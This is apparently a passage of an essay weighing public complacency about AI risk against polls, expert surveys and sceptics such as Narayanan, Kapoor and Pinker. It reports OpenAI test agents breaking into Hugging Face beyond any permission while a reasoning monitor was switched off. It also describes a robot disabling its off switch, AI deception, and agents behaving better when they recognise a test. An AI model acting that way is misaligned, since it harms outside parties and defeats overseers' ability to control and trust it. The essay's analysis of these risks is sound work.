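A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter suggests how a process like Grace's could get stuck. In a hypothetical town, 100 people are privately worried about AI. One will speak at a council meeting whatever anyone else does, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the shyest, who waits for 99. All 100 end up speaking. But if the second person were slightly shyer and waited for two speakers, only the first would speak. The town would look calm, although the other 99 worried people hadn't changed.

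### In 2026 the people who make AI raised the alarm

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic head Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI head Sam Altman said he agreed about the pace, and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). More than 1,100 AI employees also publicly asked for a slower pace.

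This was a good candidate for an alarm, meaning an event after which nobody looks foolish for being frightened. People who wanted to raise the subject could now cite those who build the machines, rather than only a film or a philosopher. Most Americans polled that month favoured slowing the machines' development.

People who hear a fire alarm know they should leave, but the public got conflicting messages about how to respond to warnings about AI. The makers of AI asked for restraint. President Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. He then met several of the industry's leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

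An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Republicans were already less worried than Democrats before the autumn, so the president's remark may not explain the gap. It's unclear from the poll whether Republicans were following the president, he was following them, or both had some other reason.

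Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain arguable. The Hugging Face break-in was about as clear a warning as anyone could expect, yet people could still blame it on faulty test procedures. He seems to have been too pessimistic about embarrassment, because by 2026 people could say they feared AI without seeming odd. That change was gradual, as Grace expected. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and 70% of American voters in a poll that July agreed with it.

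Polls are a weak test of Yudkowsky's argument, however, because someone filling in an online questionnaire is much like the student alone in the room. He was mainly concerned with whether people would get up and leave while others were watching, and few of the worried respondents had done anything that visible.

### Experts are more cheerful than the public

Someone who doesn't trust her own judgement about AI could adopt the experts' view. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 American adults. The study also found that 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life.

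The public is far less optimistic than the average expert, so it hasn't simply adopted experts' views. One reason may be that few people hear from the average expert, since a researcher who resigns in alarm is much more likely to make the news than one who thinks AI will probably turn out fine. People may also discount the optimism of experts who earn their living from AI. Pew carried out the interviews in 2024 and asked about AI's effects in general, so the figures don't measure what the public or the experts thought about machines acting on their own.

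On that narrower question the experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical AI researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, or that most AI researchers think catastrophe very unlikely. People who read only the first report would have a quite different idea of what researchers believe from people who read only the second.

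AI experts disagree on what the public gets wrong about catastrophic risk. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* asked them for the top misconception, one answered that people rule out a catastrophe as impossible. Another thought people wrongly expect the risk to come from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harm to society. A third objected that the current approach would not lead to general AI.

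Strong disagreement among experts about whether autonomous machines could turn against people gives a busy person a respectable reason to think about something else, whatever the merits of the dispute. A patient whose doctors disagreed this much would probably put off an operation. Whether that is wise depends on what happens if she waits, and she would have to rely on the same doctors to tell her.

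### A company that warns about its own product

In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Will Johnson (2026) likewise writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

Quinnipiac's question doesn't separate believing what someone says from trusting him with power, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans disbelieved the warnings. Someone who believes Amodei's description of the danger may trust him less because he is building the technology he is warning about.

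In the same poll, 73% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, who were warning about that threat. At least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) must therefore have held both views. Distrust hadn't stopped these people from worrying, and for some it may have been part of the reason they worried.

Others hear the warnings as advertising. Calling a product dangerously powerful may attract investors because it implies that the product is powerful. The company may also welcome rules that a small competitor couldn't afford to follow. A commentary on the website Flux questions why the people building AI are the ones raising the alarm about it, and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than dealing with the harm they already cause.

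A listener can treat this as a question about evidence. A warning is informative only if a company would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose Joan thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She guesses that the company would issue a warning with a probability of 90% if it were, and 60% if it weren't, because warnings are good publicity. After hearing one, her estimate should rise to

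(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

That barely justifies revising a plan. If she thought the company would issue the warning in either case, her estimate shouldn't change.

Suppose the company cancels a finished product and says that the product was unsafe. Joan thinks this has a 30% chance of happening if AI is seriously dangerous and a 5% chance if it isn't, since a company would be unlikely to cancel a product just for publicity. Her estimate that AI is seriously dangerous should rise from 20% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. Her numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why an expensive action can persuade people who would ignore a speech.

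AI companies can signal both danger and safety at the same time. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, presumably at some cost, but kept selling dots, its always-on agents. A customer could reasonably ask how dangerous agents can be if a company that worries about them still sells them, and the product is much easier to notice than the cancelled release. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement about extinction risk from AI created a similar contradiction by continuing to build more capable systems. They argue that less careful people would otherwise build them, which may be true but is hard to accept for a listener who already distrusts them.

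The advertising theory does not easily explain why some people agree with the companies. The signatories in 2023 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, whose reputations depended little on chatbot sales. The motives of employees who ask for a slower pace are harder to judge. They know more than outsiders, and slowing down could cost them money, but many own shares in companies that benefit from seeming both powerful and responsible.

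The public therefore hears from few people who know the systems well and have no commercial interest in them. Amodei's first proposal, to place outside evaluators inside the companies, would provide more such people. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. It would still matter who paid the evaluators and whether they could publish bad news.

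### The press worried that warnings would crowd out real problems

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people in an editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. A week later the *Washington Post* described extinction from AI as a "purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. *Big bang, low bar* calls both pieces dismissive.

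Both could have been right about present harms, such as biased decisions and fake images, and still wrong about how readers respond. The editorial assumed that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people.

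The researchers randomly assigned people in each experiment to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

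The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
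| How serious present harms would be | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| How likely present harms are | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would, on average, pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Only one result supports *Nature*'s fear, a drop of 0.42 in how serious present harms seemed. It narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance and did not reappear a month later in a larger sample. The other results suggest that reading about the end of the world either had no effect on people's concern about present harms, such as biased software, or slightly increased it.

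The warnings modestly raised people's ratings of what AI was capable of, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. These ratings measured what people thought AI could do, not what they expected it to do. Even after the warnings, people rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two as about equal if they occurred. The impact scale stopped at 10, which may have been too low to capture the difference between a biased hiring tool and the loss of humanity, or people may not have pictured the loss of humanity very clearly.

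Hoes and Gilardi measured people's ratings immediately after they had read headlines that all conveyed the same view. Their results show that a warning can shift opinion under these favorable conditions. Outside an experiment, readers see a warning next to a denial, know who gave each, and forget most of both within days. The results therefore give no reason to think that one more warning would shift opinion much in the autumn of 2026.

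*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* accepts that the finding counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee with limited time can examine both.

The study's own publicity shows how much a headline affects what readers learn. The University of Zurich's headline, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, emphasizes that people worry more about present risks. "Warnings about extinction raise fear of extinction without reducing other fears" would have been just as accurate but given a hurried reader nearly the opposite impression.

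### An hour with a pessimist

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and audience members asked questions for another 13 minutes.

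Kestin and Soares asked the audience, before and after, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which looks like a larger change only because the bands were 20 points wide. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

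| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and was already unusually worried about AI. Its median estimate at the start was about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although that survey, unlike the event, didn't ask people to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the same sentence. The event's figures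 therefore don't represent opinion at Harvard, let alone among the public.

Self-selection probably biases the change in people's answers less than it biases their starting point, since each person's second answer is compared with their first. But people who come to hear an argument may be unusually ready to accept it, and some may have given a higher number to be polite, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average leaves out the least persuaded. There was also no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and the speaker helped to write up the results.

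The four familiarity groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates didn't rise further just because they had more room to. The newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may not have known the counterarguments. The two experts who lowered their estimates would fit the second explanation, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. A better study would invite people at random, give half of them a sceptical speaker, and ask everyone again six months later. If the newcomers' 12-point rise had disappeared by then, the talk would have had little lasting effect on them.

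### Some people see the danger and feel stuck

People who accept a warning may still do nothing about it. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. They expected denial of the risks but mostly found resignation, with one interviewee asking, "Why expend the effort?" The interviewees could list dangers, including manipulation, lost privacy and lost jobs, but gave them little attention because they saw no alternative and no way to influence what happened.

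Each person read about one of three invented crises: an algorithm that discriminated, a leak of personal data, or a blackout caused by an AI system meant to relieve an energy shortage. Later they read a related newspaper headline. They rated several statements from 1 to 10 at the start and again after each text.

| Average agreement | At the start | After the story | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
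| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Companies need stricter regulation | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

We can't judge how common resignation is from thirteen people whom the researchers chose for convenience. The study had no comparison group, and all three stories were grim, so we would expect enthusiasm to fall. None of the stories involved a machine that resisted correction, though the blackout comes close to the old worry about dependence. Meier and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

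The interviews are still useful because they show that the same people thought their own efforts were futile and wanted stricter laws almost as strongly as the scale allowed. These views are consistent, since people who believe they can't affect AI themselves have more reason to want the government to do so.

Joan may also be right about her own efforts. Suppose a new law would spare each of 300 million people a one-in-1,000 chance of being killed by an AI system, and that a letter from Joan has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it passed. The law would save 300,000 lives on average, so her letter would save an average of 0.3 of a life, which is a lot for an hour's work. But it would reduce her own chance of being killed by only one in a billion. If she considers only her own safety, she has little reason to write, and if all her neighbours think the same way, nobody writes. Butler's mill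 owner was in a similar position with his loom.

Complacent people need evidence that the danger is real, but resigned people already have it and need evidence that something would help. Another frightening headline may only confirm their belief that the problem is too big for them. None of these experiments tested that. Hoes and Gilardi's readers got five warnings and no suggestions, and it would be easy to add a group that also read about a law that had worked.

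Expressions of helplessness aren't always reliable, though, because believing that "nothing I do matters" gives people an excuse to skip a chore. Most of the homeowners who planned to test for radon never did, even though they could have.

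## Could people be right not to worry?

Saying that people fail to foresee the danger from autonomous machines assumes that the danger is real. If there is little danger, people who ignore it have either judged correctly or been lucky. Even if the danger is real, ignoring it may be sensible for someone who can't affect it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change under human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the fullest cases for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Narayanan said in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he and Kapoor were not AI sceptics and that existential threats were a valid worry.

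"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but organisations change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

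Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control starts with a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run anything important. The coffee robot would likewise fail its first trial in a kitchen and never get near a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor know that some AI systems already deceive people, but they consider this an engineering problem. They say developers can examine how a system works internally, and society can add protections outside it.

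"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic harm from a system that acts against its developer's or user's intent a "speculative" risk, and compares it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. Research might similarly show that the true risk from such AI systems is zero. But a speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily small, and the astronomers were right to keep tracking the asteroid.

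In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely even if its goals are wrong. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that some of the essay's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

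The Hugging Face break-in points to a different weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk comes mainly from using AI, so slow adoption protects people. But those agents broke into another company while OpenAI was still testing them. Waiting ten years to adopt a new system doesn't protect a hospital from one that escapes during its developer's tests. On the other hand, OpenAI later cancelled the release of a model that went beyond its instructions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a company to do.

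### Pinker and Klainerman doubt the route to disaster

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) accepted that AI has real dangers but argued that predictions of doom may be counterproductive. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, had challenged him to a debate. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously, and wants careful engineering and independent oversight. He admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

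His point about domination is a good answer to *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address the coffee robot, which disables its off switch without any desire to dominate.

Pinker also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "big" can mean tall, wide or heavy. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming.

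Alexander has the better argument about whether AI will keep improving. But Pinker's remark about experiments still matters, because a machine that has to run experiments in the world needs time, and people may notice what it is doing.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI systems can keep improving themselves without people. He grants that some systems already improve parts of their own software, but compares this to chemists making many of the components of a living cell without being able to assemble one that sustains itself. If he is right, a sudden leap to an unstoppable machine is unlikely. But an agent that can't redesign itself could still escape control and do serious damage if it had access to enough computers.

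People can also doubt that the danger is near without dismissing it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, thought the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September had exaggerated what AI would do soon. Marcus still found the researcher's account of the companies plausible and disconcerting.

### Experts' numbers depend on the question and the people

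Many AI researchers put the risk well above zero. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the survey put the question. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These researchers had all presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to advertise AI products is a poor explanation for their answers.

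Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put more detailed questions to AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
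|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks far more alarming, but the catastrophes it covers could be purely financial. Its 272 experts, surveyed in three rounds in late 2025, judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in losses. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass the financial threshold without any deaths.

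The choice of experts matters at least as much as the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The specialists may know something the forecasters don't, or people who fear AI may be more likely to specialise in it.

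Survey forecasts can also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median forecast for when machines will be as capable as humans moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart.

Researchers also don't seem to think much about extinction. When a British survey let them describe their concerns in their own words, existential risk didn't make the top ten, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Americans similarly express high concern when a pollster names the danger, but almost none when Gallup asks an open question. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% may still worry mostly about biased software from day to day.

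Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at the research organisation RAND, rejects all these numbers. In the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he calls them "prophecies" because each relies on assumptions that nobody can test. This is a fair criticism of the sceptics' 0.12% as well as Alexander's 20%. Vermeer and his colleagues had studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They found large obstacles to each, but wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

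The public looks too calm on one estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so the estimate is only partly about machines acting on their own, and the experts could be wrong. Still, it is odd that the public is so gloomy about AI in general but thinks a specific disaster is less likely than the experts do.

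### The break-ins showed disobedience without malice

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted against outsiders without anyone's permission, but they showed no sign of wanting to harm human life. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they were investigating a grading check that OpenAI never ran.

The absence of malice is only mildly reassuring, because the argument for worrying does not depend on malice. The incidents are also weak evidence that machines could kill people on a large scale. Breaking into a company's computers is very different from running a factory or releasing a pathogen, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents could have done either.

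*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, rated the year's incidents Level 2, the middle of a scale from 0 to 4. The L.A. Times column blames the people in charge, saying they encouraged the agents' behaviour and then stopped paying attention. MINT Research's summary partly supports this. Software that reads the agents' written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running during the tests.

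A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the fix was easy and already existed, and a worried person can just as reasonably reply that if specialists at a leading company didn't switch it on, others probably won't either. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will produce sooner or later. The term means that we should expect more of these failures, even though it sounds soothing.

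### Counting false alarms depends on the list

People have heard this sort of warning before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists popular predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilisation, and points out that civilisation is still here. Someone who has lived through several of these may reasonably listen to the next one with less interest. (Palladium accepts that each prediction needs its own assessment.)

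But anyone who had warned about the dangers of some other industries would have been right. Narayanan and Kapoor mention steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, clothing factories and early aircraft as industries in which competing companies neglected safety. Some of the dangers on Palladium's list haven't passed either, since the planet is still warming and thousands of nuclear weapons still exist. It would also be strange to count a warning as a mistake when the harm was avoided because people listened. In the 1980s, for example, scientists warned that chemicals in fridges and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out.

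Predictions of human extinction are also hard to judge by their track record, because nobody would survive a correct one. People looking back will always find only false alarms, whether the risks were tiny or humanity was lucky.

Even without that problem, a short list of failed predictions proves little. If five comparable predictions of the end of civilisation were all wrong, and each had the same chance *p* of being right, then the formula used for Joan's payments, (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, gives an upper bound on *p* of about 45%, so five false alarms are compatible with nearly half of all such alarms being true.

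Narayanan and Kapoor say the old industries were dangerous because companies could make other people pay for their accidents and customers couldn't judge safety for themselves. The same is largely true of AI. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack that began in OpenAI's test, and Joan can't inspect the model that pays her clients' bills. Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulation that makes companies bear the costs of their accidents, which has worked before.

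### Bias can explain either side

Habit, distance and dependence may explain why people are calm about AI, but they can't show that calm people are wrong. A man may believe that a bridge is safe only because his father built it, but the bridge may still be safe, and someone has to inspect it to find out.

Biases can also make people too afraid. In Gulf News' *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, the psychologist Iris Berent argues that people instinctively treat minds and physical objects as separate kinds of thing. A machine that seems to think conflicts with this belief, so people assume it has a mind of its own and expect it to rebel, like the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. Slovic's work on dread also predicts that people will overestimate new dangers that seem uncontrollable.

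Sceptics can attribute the worry to an ancient fear, and worried people can reply that sceptics have grown too used to their laptops. Both could be right, but neither explanation would show whether autonomous machines could turn against people.

Berent accepts that her theory doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible. She separately judged it a remote prospect because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, listed McDonald's restaurants when someone asked for restaurants that weren't McDonald's. This evidence is less convincing now, but it was about machines, so anyone could check it again later.

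The best way to decide between the two sides is to find where their predictions differ. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers should catch most failures in testing, and unauthorised actions should become rarer as engineers learn from them. If the worried researchers are right, repairs that work on today's agents should fail on more capable ones, and agents should behave better when they recognise a test than when they don't.

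Suppose agents currently take a harmful unauthorised action in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, both in tests and in ordinary use. If both figures fall to 0.5 as agents become more capable, the sceptics' case becomes stronger. If the figure falls to 0.5 in tests but rises to 3 in ordinary use, the tests no longer predict how agents behave in use, and there is good reason for alarm. Only the companies can count these actions at present, so outsiders would need access to their records.

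### Ten hours of study are worth a tenth of a cent

Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for not learning something because it would take more effort than it is worth. Anthony Downs applied the idea to voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). It also applies to Joan, who already had little selfish reason to write a letter about AI.

Suppose she would need ten hours to form a sound opinion on AI policy. Her time is worth $50 an hour, so the study costs her $500. It gives her a one-in-ten-million chance of getting a better policy adopted, and that policy would reduce each American's chance of being killed by AI by one in 1,000. Suppose also that a life is worth $10 million, which is close to the figures American regulators use.

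| Whose lives Joan counts | Value of the better policy | Value of her ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own | $10,000 | $0.001 |
| All 300 million Americans' | $3 trillion | $300,000 |

Joan would spend $500 to gain a tenth of a cent if she counts only her own life, but the study is worth 600 times what it costs if she counts everyone's.

If AI were certain to kill her unless the policy changed, her own stake would rise to $10 million, but one ten-millionth of that is still only $1. A selfish person who reasons perfectly would therefore not bother to study AI policy, however dangerous AI was. So widespread ignorance of AI policy isn't evidence that the danger is small or that people are irrational.

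The $300,000 estimate is too high, because study doesn't guarantee a correct opinion. If ten hours of study raise Joan's chance of backing the better policy from 50% to 60%, and backing the worse one does as much harm as backing the better one does good, the value falls to $60,000. That is still a lot, but ten hours spent on malaria or road safety might also be worth thousands of dollars to strangers, and few people spend their evenings that way. It would be unfair to demand that Joan do so only for AI.

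The excuse applies to national policy, where her influence is tiny, but not to her own agent. Nobody else will check its payments, and half an hour of her attention can determine whether a client loses money.

### Present harms may deserve to come first

People who worry about surveillance or lost jobs but never about machines escaping control may have their priorities right. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as discrimination, inequality and the concentration of power matter far more than a takeover. Researchers can already measure many of these harms, and governments have some idea how to reduce them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures designed for a superintelligent machine would make things worse if no such machine arrives.

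Some precautions help whether or not machines ever turn against people. A power company that improves its computer security is safer from both criminals and a runaway AI agent, so its engineers don't have to decide which threat is more likely.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that readers of warnings about extinction don't seem to lose interest in present harms. Budgets are less flexible, though, so it helps to compare the dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the chance of losing 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, by 2100 is 2%. That is roughly 16 million expected deaths, or about 220,000 a year. With rapid progress the chance is 10%, or about 1.1 million expected deaths a year. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization.

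On these figures, someone who devotes her career to road safety is hardly neglecting a much larger danger. But the calculation uses the median forecast, which doesn't reflect how high the most worried experts' estimates were, and assumes the smallest disaster that meets the institute's definition. It also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

Governments made roads safer by studying thousands of crashes, and they can treat discrimination and job losses similarly, by correcting mistakes as they appear. But if people permanently lose control of AI systems, they won't be able to correct that mistake. This is a good reason to spend something on prevention now, even for someone who thinks present harms should get most of the money.

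### When "complacency" is the right word

The word "complacency" fits best when a person can get the evidence, can act on it, and would do more even if the sceptics were right about extinction.

The word "fail" fits whoever left the monitoring software off during OpenAI's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will take over, say developers should deal with deception throughout development and use, so leaving it off was a failure by the sceptics' standards too. The word would also fit Joan if the company told her it had replaced the model inside her agent and she still left the payment approvals off. If nobody told her, it fits the company better.

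The word doesn't fit Pinker or Klainerman, who may be wrong but have considered the arguments and rejected them. It also doesn't fit a pensioner who votes according to his electricity bill because he can't see what his vote would do about AI. And it is hard to apply to the public as a whole while informed estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

A senator about to vote on AI rules who has never asked what happens if an agent ignores its instructions is in a different position. Her vote is one of a hundred, and her staff could do the ten hours of reading for her.
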